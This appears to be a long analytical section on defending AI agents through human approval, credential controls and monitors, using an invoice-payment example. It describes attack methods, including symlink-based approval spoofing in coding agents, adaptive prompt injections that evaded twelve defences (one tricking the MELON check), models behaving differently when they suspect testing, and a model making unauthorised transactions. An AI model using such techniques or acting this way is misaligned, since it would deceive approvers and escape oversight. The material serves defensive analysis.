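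GitHub now uses a check of this kind against stolen credentials. Attackers had been using them to push malicious workflows, which ran on GitHub's servers and stole more credentials. On 28 July 2026, GitHub announced that it would hold runs it identifies as potentially malicious until a collaborator with write access approves them in an authenticated web session. A thief with only a GitHub API token could push a malicious workflow but couldn't approve its run.

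The hold covers only public repositories on github.com, so it would not protect private ones like those 1Password's attacker copied source code from. GitHub has not disclosed which signals trigger the hold or how often it expects the hold to be wrong, and TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that some malicious runs may go undetected. GitHub's announcement also doesn't require a second person to approve a held run, so an attacker who controls a maintainer's signed-in browser might be able to both push the workflow and approve it.

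Two-person approval deals with a single stolen account more directly. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes an Intune feature that applies a protected change only after a different administrator's account has approved it. After the Stryker attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) recommended requiring this approval for wiping devices and changing administrators' roles. Role changes matter because an attacker who can appoint approvers can appoint a second account they control. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* describes a similar feature, which a super administrator can turn on or off. A company that uses it should test whether one administrator can turn it off alone.

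Two people can still collude, and an attacker can still steal two accounts. Suppose each of the invoice company's five approvers has a 2% chance of having their account stolen each year, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker gets at least one account in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The chance of getting at least two is about 0.4%, and lower if the attacker has to hold both at the same time.

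But the approvers share a sign-in system and a help desk, and the same fake email can reach all five. If there is a 1% chance each year that something they share exposes several accounts at once, the total risk rises from 0.4% to about 1.4%, most of it from what they have in common. Adding a third approver would do little to reduce this shared risk, but having the second approver sign in through a separate system would help more. Neither measure helps when a forged letter deceives two honest approvers.

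Spending and rate limits work even if nobody has noticed that a credential was stolen. On 16 October 2026, attackers broke into OpenCode Console, a service that stores programmers' keys to AI models. Users reported unauthorised charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). Seemant Sehgal of the security company BreachLock recommends separate keys for each project and a spending cap enforced by the model provider, so that attackers who break into the tool can't lift the cap.

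A cap still lets an attacker spend up to the limit in every period. It also applies to each customer separately, so an attacker with hundreds of customers' keys can take a little from each. An attacker who wants to hurt the invoice company rather than steal from it can use up the day's €50,000 on early payments to real suppliers, so the monitor refuses every other invoice until midnight.

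## What remains when an authorised person approves malicious content?

An attacker who can deceive an approver doesn't need to steal the approver's account. The employee who approved the forged letter was signed in to her own account, so stronger sign-in controls would not have stopped her.

An approval is an endorsement. It either raises the trust given to content, as a maintainer's label does for a stranger's issue on GitHub, or permits an action that the monitor would otherwise refuse. Systems need endorsements. Without them, the invoice company could never add a supplier, because every request for a new account starts with an email from outside. But once an account is on the list, the monitor will allow payments to it, so the safety of the company's money depends on whether the approver can tell a false request from a real one.

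### How much one approval covers

The damage from a mistaken approval depends on its scope.

| What the person approves | Example | What one mistake lets through |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Run this command once | That command |
| One item | Add this bank account to the supplier list | Every later use of the item; for the account, up to €50,000 a day |
| A source as it is now | Trust the files in this project folder today | Anything already in the folder |
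| Everything the source later supplies | Trust the folder after every update, or let a plug-in update itself | Anything added later by anyone who can change the source |

Software often covers the last two with a single prompt. A developer who clicks to trust a project folder may have looked at a few of its files as they are that day. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026) relays a security researcher's example of how this goes wrong. An attacker takes over one engineer's account and adds a malicious change to a shared repository. The engineer's colleagues receive the change the next time they synchronise, and because they have already trusted the folder, their approval covers a file that didn't exist when they gave it.

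An approval can also permit much more than it appears to. Claude Code users can write rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had done so by June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of these rules allow every command. Many others allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run other commands.

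Approvals in AGATE are at the narrow end because each covers one exact request and expires. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes approvals of intermediate scope for agents with long-term memory. Text from outside stays hidden from the main model until someone confirms it, and the confirmation covers that exact text for one named tool. The confirmation isn't tied to a particular task, purpose or time, or to the other details of the request. In an invoice system built this way, an approver might confirm a bank account for a €40 refund and, months later, an amount of €40,000 for a different payee. The agent could then combine the two, although nobody approved a payment of €40,000 to that account.

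### When endorsement is safe

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) argues that whether a program can safely endorse untrusted data depends on who was allowed to read the data.

One example is a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob send bids to an auctioneer they both trust. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but suppose the system lets him use it in a calculation. He submits "Alice's bid plus one". If Alice has bid 500, Bob's bid is 501, and he wins by the smallest possible margin without learning her figure. The auctioneer wrongly endorsed the bid as Bob's own choice when it depended on a secret he couldn't see.

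Cecchetti and colleagues therefore allow an endorsement only if the authors of the data could have read it. They call this transparent endorsement. In simplified form, if *W(x)* is the set of untrusted people who may have influenced *x*, and *R(x)* is the set of people permitted to read it, the rule is

*endorse x only if W(x) ⊆ R(x)*

Bob influenced his bid but wasn't permitted to read it, so the auctioneer must refuse it. If the system keeps Alice's bid out of Bob's calculations, Bob can read his own bid and the auctioneer can accept it.

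The same rule protects a password check by requiring that the guesser be able to read the guess. Otherwise, faulty code could submit the stored password as the guess and let in someone who doesn't know it. Cecchetti and colleagues build the rule into a small programming language and prove that every program its checker accepts obeys it. They combine it with its counterpart for releasing secrets, an older rule that keeps attackers from influencing what a program releases. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021), a later paper on a related language, states that its own rules don't prevent this kind of manipulation in general and cites Cecchetti and colleagues' language as one that does.

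An agent can easily break the rule when it prepares a request for a human approver. Suppose a fraudster emails the invoice agent to change a supplier's bank details and adds, "Please quote our latest order number and the balance you owe us." The agent looks both up and files a request that mentions order 7731 and €8,400 outstanding. The approver knows that outsiders can't see these figures and takes them as evidence that the sender is the real supplier, when the agent added them itself. The fraudster influenced the request's text but isn't permitted to read the order record, so the rule forbids endorsing the request. The company could comply by showing the email and the order record side by side, so the approver sees which facts the sender supplied.

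The rule doesn't check whether content is true. A forged letter passes because the forger can read every word of it. Whether the forgery succeeds then depends on what the approver sees and how they act on it.

### The approver sees the wrong thing

*GhostApproval*, published in July 2026 by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that a malicious project could make all six AI coding tools tested change a file outside the project. The attack used a symbolic link, an entry in a folder that leads to a file somewhere else. The link's name looked harmless, but the file it led to could control, for example, who may log in to the computer.

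| Tool | What the developer saw | Vendor's response by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A prompt with the harmless name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the harmless name | Fixed in May |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the harmless name | Rejected the report; current versions show a warning |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the tool had written the file | Fixed in May |
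| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the tool had written the file | Acknowledged the report; no fix |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged the report; no fix |

In Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the file as a shell configuration file, but the approval prompt mentioned only an edit to "project_settings.json", so the developer didn't see the information they needed.

The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. It also notes that another security company, Adversa AI, had published the same pattern in May after testing six coding agents, including some of the same ones. Because the two teams worked separately, the problem is unlikely to be one vendor's isolated mistake.

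To prevent this, Wiz recommends that a tool work out the real destination before it asks for approval, warn the developer if the destination is outside the project, and write nothing until the developer approves. More generally, the monitor should produce the prompt from the request it is about to carry out rather than from the agent's description, since an attacker may control the agent. This makes the code that displays the prompt part of the trusted base. Jiang and colleagues state that their proofs depend on the display being faithful.

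A vendor then has to show a link's real destination in every interface. In November 2026, 송 reported a researcher's claim that Claude Code's extension for the editor VS Code still showed only the link's name in version 2.1.322, although the command-line version shows the destination. The extension has more than 30 million installations. The claim comes from one researcher, reported by two security news sites, and needs independent confirmation, but anyone with the extension could check it in a few minutes. Until there is a fix, the researcher advises developers to check a path's real destination themselves before approving.

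Even a correct approval prompt works only if the reader understands it. A developer who sees the true path of a login file still has to know that a stranger's project should not change it.

### Was GhostApproval a vulnerability?

Anthropic told Wiz that the case fell outside its threat model. When starting the session, the developer had confirmed that they trusted the folder, and they had then approved the edit. Wiz replied that informed consent requires accurate information and called the developer's consent "formally present but substantively empty".

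Anthropic's argument relies on two approvals, but the approval of the edit can't support it because the developer agreed to change one file and the tool changed another. If the invoice company's approval screen showed one bank account and the system added a different one to the supplier list, nobody would think the employee had authorised the second account.

A better defence of the vendor's position is that the developer chose to trust the folder. Once trusted, a malicious project can do harm in many ways that don't involve links. The Hacker News describes a worm that planted configuration files for AI agents in Microsoft repositories, so that its code ran as soon as a developer opened the project in one of several coding agents. Showing the correct file name in an edit prompt would not have stopped it. Every threat model excludes some harms, and a vendor can reasonably exclude those from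 folders that users have chosen to trust.

But Claude Code asked about the edit anyway. According to 송, Anthropic told the researcher who reported the problem in the VS Code extension that the prompt itself is sufficient and that the details shown in it are not part of the security control. The researcher objected that if trusting a folder covers every link in it, there is no reason to ask before following one. Anthropic's position is also hard to accept because, although a prompt without reliable details might help a developer who expected no edits, it gives everyone else nothing to base a decision on.

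Anthropic has also treated links as a security matter elsewhere in Claude Code. OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) records a flaw that let Claude Code open a file the user had explicitly denied it, if it had access to a link to that file. GCVE's *GHSA-4q92-rfm6-2cqx* records a similar flaw, fixed in version 2.1.7. These cases differ from GhostApproval because the user had refused access, so nobody could claim consent. But both fixes apply the user's decision to the file itself, whatever path leads to it, and it would be odd to treat approvals differently.

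Wiz's argument also has limits. It applies only to the three tools whose prompts showed the wrong name. Augment showed no prompt, and Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote the file before the user could approve it, so those tools lacked the control and there was no consent to examine. The argument also shows only that the prompt failed. It doesn't settle how far a vendor must protect a developer who has trusted a malicious project, and Wiz says it doesn't have the definitive answer. Wiz points out that Google, AWS and Cursor fixed the problem, but they may have done so because the fix took little work. Wiz also has a commercial interest, since its post advertises a product that detects the attack.

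The two companies also disagree about dates. Anthropic says its warning about links shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. Both could be right if the early warning didn't cover the case Wiz tested, but neither has shown this.

Wiz has the better case on the narrow question, because an approval that names the wrong file isn't an endorsement of anything. Anthropic can still exclude malicious folders from its threat model, but it should then tell developers so when they decide whether to trust a folder. The researcher in 송's article couldn't find the exclusion in the public guide to Anthropic's bug-reporting programme. A company whose developers use such a tool should record harmful content in a trusted folder as an open risk.

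### The approver does not look

A correct prompt helps only if the approver reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's August post reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic offers as a sign that they examine plans more closely. But they may also reject a plan because they would have designed the program differently.

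An experiment in the same post gives better evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. The testers stopped it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks each tool call in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals also show how often the two overlapped:

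| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the human reviewers to the classifier would have caught six more of the 1,053 commands, and 110 would still have got past both. The reviewers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

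Anthropic published these results to justify its own decision to make auto mode the default. It had also committed itself publicly before the figures came out. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying that, for the main categories of risk, auto mode's risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably lowered their detection rate, but knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger, but human review would still look unreliable even if the true detection rate were well above the measured 13.6%.

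The classifier's 89% is less reliable as a general figure because the experiment used clearly dangerous commands. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of an earlier version of auto mode on 128 ambiguous scenarios, in which the classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, its miss rate on attacks designed to get past it fell from 12% to 7%.

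Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so part of the difference may come from who chose each mode and what work they used it for.

Two remedies for inattention work well together. One is to let software handle routine cases. The other is to ask people only about decisions that matter, so that prompts are rare enough to get their attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

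Software that handles routine cases will miss some attacks, and it may hand hard cases back to a person. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so an injected instruction that keeps triggering blocks might bring the decision back to the developer. A developer who has seen few approval prompts that day may well be more alert than the testers were, but the experiment didn't test that.

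Adding a second approver helps less than one might hope. If each approver independently catches 13.6% of malicious requests, at least one of the two catches

*1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%*

The real figure could be lower, because an approver who sees that a colleague has already agreed may look less carefully. The invoice company is better placed than a busy programmer, because suppliers rarely change banks and its approvers may see only a few requests a week. The company can keep this advantage by not using the approval screen for trivial confirmations.

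### The approver looks but cannot tell

Attention doesn't help if the approver can't see any difference between malicious and genuine content. The best-known example involves ordinary software, the XZ Utils compression tools that most Linux systems include. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained them for years. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, pressed Collin to accept more help. By 2023, Jia Tan could publish new versions.

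Two versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. On some systems it would have let its owner run commands through SSH, the standard service for logging in to a server remotely. Most of the malicious code was hidden in compressed test files, where a reviewer expects to find unreadable data. The script that activated it was in the packages people downloaded but not in the public repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, announced the discovery on 29 March 2024, after noticing that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

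That script was not in the public code, so a reviewer who read every line would not have found it. Collin also gave his decisive approval to a person, so it covered everything that person would later publish. He gave it after the person had done roughly two years of good work, about as much evidence as a volunteer project ever gets.

The approver therefore needs evidence that the attacker doesn't control, which more careful reading can't provide. Before changing a supplier's bank details, an employee can call the supplier on a number already on file, not the one in the letter. A software project can build its packages automatically from the public code, so that the packages people download match the code that reviewers could read. Either measure would stop a forger who controls only the letter or the package. The call would still fail if the fraudster had also taken over the supplier's phone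 line, or if a dishonest employee at the supplier confirmed the false account.

Adding reviewers is another possible remedy. In a shared version of PerMIT, an item that enough users have confirmed becomes available to everyone without further checks. Jiang and colleagues show in simulations that reviewers' accuracy matters more to safety than their number. A simple calculation shows why. If each reviewer independently misses a malicious item with probability *m*, all *n* miss it with probability *mⁿ*. Ten reviewers who each catch 90% of malicious items would all miss the same one once in ten billion cases, while ten who each catch 13.6% would do so 23% of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a good forgery deceives different people for the same reason. Jiang and colleagues find that correlated mistakes raise the risk, and recommend drawing reviewers from different groups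 of users and different models.

Language models can also act as reviewers. In the PerMIT tests, no attack succeeded when a model made the confirmation decisions. But even when the system accepted every request, attacks succeeded only 0 to 10% of the time, depending on the agent's model, so they were not a severe test of the reviewer. Jiang and colleagues leave open how a model reviewer would cope with an attacker who keeps adjusting the text until it passes. They also note that "trusted" in their system means that someone authorised the content, not that the content is true.

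### The content changes after approval

An approver can understand and approve a harmless request, and the system can still carry out a different one. Suppose the employee opens a request to add an account ending in 4410, which she has confirmed by telephone. While she reads, a hijacked agent edits the stored request so that the account ends in 9027. If her approval is attached to "request 58" rather than the contents she read, the monitor adds the wrong account.

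The remedy is to attach the approval to the content itself with a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns content of any length into a short string of fixed length, which works like a fingerprint. The same content always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different one, and with a sound function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two contents that match. The monitor uses it as follows:

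1. It assembles the complete request *x*, including the tool, the supplier and the account number.
2. It shows *x* to the approver.
3. If she approves, it stores the hash *h(x)* with her name, the time and an expiry date, where the agent can't change them.
4. Just before it acts, it computes the hash of the request *x′* that it is about to carry out, and proceeds only if *h(x′) = h(x)*.

In the example, the edited request has a different hash, so the monitor rejects it. The same method would fix a weakness in GitHub's approval labels, which stay on an issue even if its author rewrites it.

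The hash protects only what goes into it. If it covers just a file name and the new text, the name could be a link that leads somewhere else by the time the tool writes. The request therefore has to include the real destination, and the tool has to write to exactly that file. A plug-in's hash has to cover the other components the plug-in loads. If the plug-in fetches instructions from a website each time it runs, its hash stays the same whatever the website returns, so the company would have to forbid such downloads or treat the approval as covering everything the website may ever supply.

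A matching hash shows that the content hasn't changed, but a forged letter can also have a valid hash. The hash also doesn't limit when or why the system reuses the content, which is why the monitor in the example stores an expiry date. Approvals can also be difficult to cancel. In PerMIT, when the community removes a harmful item from the shared memory, users who had already confirmed it keep their own copies and can go on using them with the same tool unless each user deletes theirs. An organisation that relies on approvals therefore needs a record of who approved which content, and a way to withdraw an approval everywhere at once.

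The main drawback of binding approvals to exact content is that every change needs a new approval. A company whose agents use 20 plug-ins, each updated weekly, would face 1,040 approvals a year, and approvers would soon be approving them without reading. The company could reduce the load by showing approvers only what has changed since the last version, or by asking again only when a plug-in requests wider permissions. Both would help against a clumsy attacker, but they might not have caught the xz backdoor, which needed no new permissions and arrived largely as changes to test files that looked like routine maintenance.

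## How can the remaining risk be measured?

Whether 1,040 plug-in approvals a year are worth the trouble depends on how much loss they prevent. To find out, a company has to quantify the risk from attacks that its policy doesn't stop, and some of those attacks have no good estimates.

### Expected yearly loss

The basic measure is the expected yearly loss, which is what the company would lose per year on average over many years:

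*E = Σ aᵢ × sᵢ × Lᵢ*

For each threat *i*, *aᵢ* is the number of attempts in a year, *sᵢ* is the share of attempts that succeed, and *Lᵢ* is the loss from each success. The company multiplies these three numbers for each threat, then adds up the results for all the threats on its list.

The following figures for the invoice company are invented. Fraudsters send it 40 false invoices a year. The monitor blocks 30 of them because the account isn't on the supplier list. The other ten, which come with a request to change a supplier's bank details, go to an approver, who misses 20% of them. Each one that gets through costs €15,000, so the expected annual loss is 10 × 0.2 × €15,000 = €30,000.

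An attacker could also steal an approver's account. At the 2% yearly risk per account assumed earlier, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 9.6%. Assuming a loss of €50,000, which is one day's payment limit, this threat adds about €4,800 to the expected yearly loss. The two threats together come to about €34,800.

The total depends heavily on the approver's miss rate. A rate of 50% raises the first sum from €30,000 to €75,000, and the 86% rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment would raise it to about €130,000. The second sum depends on how soon the company notices the theft. If the attacker could take €200,000 over three days, the expected loss from stolen accounts would be about €19,200.

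Any threat the company leaves out counts as zero. The €34,800 doesn't include inflated invoices from listed suppliers or genuine invoices that a hijacked agent ignores, so the true figure is higher.

The loss in a single year can also differ widely from the average. Even if the approver misses each forged request independently with a 20% probability, she will catch all ten in about 11% of years and miss at least five in about 3%. A year without fraud is therefore weak evidence that the approvals work, and the company should be able to absorb an occasional loss of €75,000.

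### When the worst case is the better measure

Suppose one threat has a 10% chance per year of costing €50,000, and another has a 0.1% chance per year of costing €5 million. Both have an expected loss of €5,000 a year. A company with €1 million in the bank would survive the first but not the second, so for the second it needs to know the blast radius (how much damage one incident could do) as well as the expected loss.

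The blast radius is also the better measure when nobody can estimate how often an attack will happen or succeed. It requires knowing only what the attacker could reach and which limits would still apply. If a supplier on the list is dishonest, only the daily limit restricts how much it can take, so halving that limit halves the maximum loss, however likely the fraud is.

However, a company that looked only at worst cases would spend as much on an unlikely danger as on one it faces every week. Also, the daily cap limits how much money can be stolen, but some harms, such as those from leaked customer records, have no similar limit.

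### What an attack success rate measures

For prompt injection, researchers can measure *s* in tests as the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The rate applies only to the attacks, agent and setting tested. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

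A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

If 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios for browser agents running Claude Opus 5. By the same calculation, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%. This bound assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks the agent will face, but in practice testers choose them.

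Small rates matter because attackers can try again. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

If each attempt independently has a *p* = 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes *k* = 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting in at least once. A test in which all 300 attempts fail can't rule out a success rate of about 1%, so it can't rule out that such an attacker will probably get in.

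Real results don't follow this formula closely, as the table shows with published figures for three Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 5 figures come from the model's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model), as quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

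| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks never work in nine scenarios out of ten, and work 10% of the time in the tenth. The average success rate on one attempt is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 10% of scenarios, rather than the 63% expected if every scenario had a 1% success rate. However, if a company's agent resembles the tenth scenario, an attacker who tries 100 times is almost certain to succeed.

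An adaptive attacker breaks the independence assumption in the other direction. Each failure can help the next attempt, for example if the agent's reply to a false invoice mentions why it refused to pay, so the chance of success rises with each attempt. The attacker may also run the same model privately and test thousands of versions before sending anything. The company's mail log would then show a single attempt, and a success rate measured with older, fixed attacks would be a poor guide to that attempt's chance of success.

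### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested how much it matters when attackers adapt to a defence. They took 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with whichever of their methods seemed most likely to work against it.

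Three of the methods are automated. One uses the model's internal calculations to find which changes in wording bring it closer to obeying. Another trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they score well. A third keeps the most promising attacks, has a language model vary them, and repeats this over many rounds. The fourth method was an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

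| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks outside text or repeats the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95%, against as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| Adds an optimised safety prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96%, against 2% for fixed attacks |
| Trains the model on known attacks | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
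| Scans text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Scans text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a check unknown to the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Relies on a check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop users from getting forbidden content out of a model, while the others deal with prompt injection. The tests also differed, so the table doesn't rank the defences.

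An attack on MELON illustrates adaptation. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the outside text and not from the user, so MELON flags it. The adapted attack told the model to ignore the malicious instructions if it was only summarising, so the malicious call appeared only in the first run and MELON did not flag it.

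Automated attacks missed weaknesses that people found. On a selected subset of cases, the search method succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded on every case.

The high rates show that successful attacks exist and that a determined attacker can find them, but a rate of 95% doesn't mean that 95% of malicious emails would work. The researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and against the detectors their search had access to the detector's confidence score, which a fraudster writing to the invoice company would not normally see. None of the 12 defences enforces fixed rules on the agent's actions from outside the model, so the study doesn't show that a reference monitor would fail in the same way.

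Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust and can at best show that a serious attempt to break it failed. A buyer should therefore ask who attacked the product, what they knew about it and how long they tried. Calling the attacker "adaptive" doesn't answer these questions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate, which it treats as a meaningful risk, against an "adaptive adversary" that combined several known techniques. That adversary may be much weaker than one who designs new attacks against a particular defence.

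### RATION

*RATION* (2026), by Du, Chaudhari and colleagues at the AI company Perplexity and two American universities, uses measured risk to control an agent while it works. It addresses the problem that permitted steps can add up to harm. In the paper's example, a line planted in a log makes an agent restart a service over and over. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline.

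RATION works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and extracts explicit limits, such as a named email recipient or at most $200 per transfer.
2. The same model matches the request to a category of similar past tasks. Their records supply a list of tools that such tasks need, and normal ranges for three quantities: tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and tokens. The threshold for each quantity is the level that 95% of harmless runs stayed within.
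3. During the task, ordinary software checks every tool call. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool outside the list.
4. If a call would exceed one of the thresholds, the software holds it and asks the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half.

RATION's thresholds don't limit the worst case. If the threshold for tool calls is 20, it rises to 30 after the first warning and to 45 after the second, so a hijacked agent can continue after each warning. The counts also ignore the size of the harm. An email and a €40,000 payment each count as one call that affects the outside world. RATION measures how unusual a run is, which helps detect attacks, but it doesn't estimate the expected loss.

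Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks, using GPT-5.4 for DTap and GPT-4.1 for the rest. The table gives attack success rates and the share of users' tasks that the agent completed while under attack.

| Benchmark | Attack success without defence | With RATION | Tasks completed without defence | With RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
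| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

RATION's results are good, since many defences reduce attacks by stopping the agent from completing its tasks. Tool Filter, for example, had a lower attack success rate than RATION on DTap (11.2%), but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks. RATION's weakest results were on DTap, where an automated attacker generates the attacks instead of filling in fixed templates.

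The paper reports the zero on ASB with a 95% margin of plus or minus 0.0, which no finite test can justify. The other ASB results are consistent with 400 attacked runs. If that was the number of runs, the upper bound under the 3/*n* rule is about 0.75%.

Most of the protection came from ordinary access rules. On AgentDyn, the explicit limits alone cut attack success from 53.7% to 9.1%, and the tool list reduced it to 5.9%. The thresholds brought it down to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. In the telecoms part of DTap, the attack success rate was 6.4% with or without the thresholds.

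In the telecoms tests, fixed attacks on RATION succeeded 6.4% of the time, while two automated methods that adapted to it succeeded 12.0% and 15.7% of the time. One of those methods came from the study by Nasr and colleagues. Most of the successful attacks altered the descriptions that tell the agent what each tool does, which RATION's threat model assumes are trustworthy. When Du and colleagues added a check that restores the original descriptions, the success rates of both automated methods fell to 1.2%. That figure is convincing only if the attacker also had a chance to adapt to the new check.

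### Results in recent system cards

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that collects successful injections in public contests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 1,810 of these attacks. The passage Schneier quotes from the Opus 5 card covers Anthropic's models and several rival models.

| Model | Source of the figure | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Safeguards |
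|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | not given | 8.5% | On |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | not given | 27.0% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | not given | 20.0% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% | Not stated |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different results in the two cards, although the testing company and the number of attempts were the same. The tests may have used different sets of attacks or settings, so the figures of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra do not show that Opus 5 is about four times as robust. Comparisons within one card are more reliable, and both cards show clear progress from one model to the next.

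In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of injections in outside content, up from 96.23%. This figure is an average over single queries. A failure rate of 0.21% per query gives about 3% over 15 independent attempts, so repetition would explain only about a third of the gap between 0.21% and Gray Swan's 8.5%. Gray Swan's attacks may also be harder.

Safeguards can greatly reduce risk, but they don't always make an agent safe. In the Opus 4.6 tests with a graphical interface, they lowered the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A company reading a system card has to check whether its own product includes the safeguards used in the test.

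The Astra card also reports harm that occurs without an injected instruction. OpenAI placed the model in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, or 4.3% when it was given instructions on when to ask for approval. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't predict how often Astra would make them in ordinary use. But they support keeping a payment limit in the monitor even if prompt injection becomes rare.

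Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it includes. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in both models' output than in that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured attack success rates will be too low.

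### What these tests leave unmeasured

A benchmark measures at most one of the three factors in the expected-loss formula, the attack success rate. It doesn't measure how many attackers will try or how much damage each success will do.

None of these tests measures how often accounts are stolen or actions are approved by mistake. RATION's threat model assumes the user's request is trustworthy, so an attacker who signs in with a stolen account would count as a trusted user. The injection results in the system cards measure whether a model obeys malicious text, so they don't cover a forged letter with no hidden text, which can deceive an approver even if the model resists every injection.

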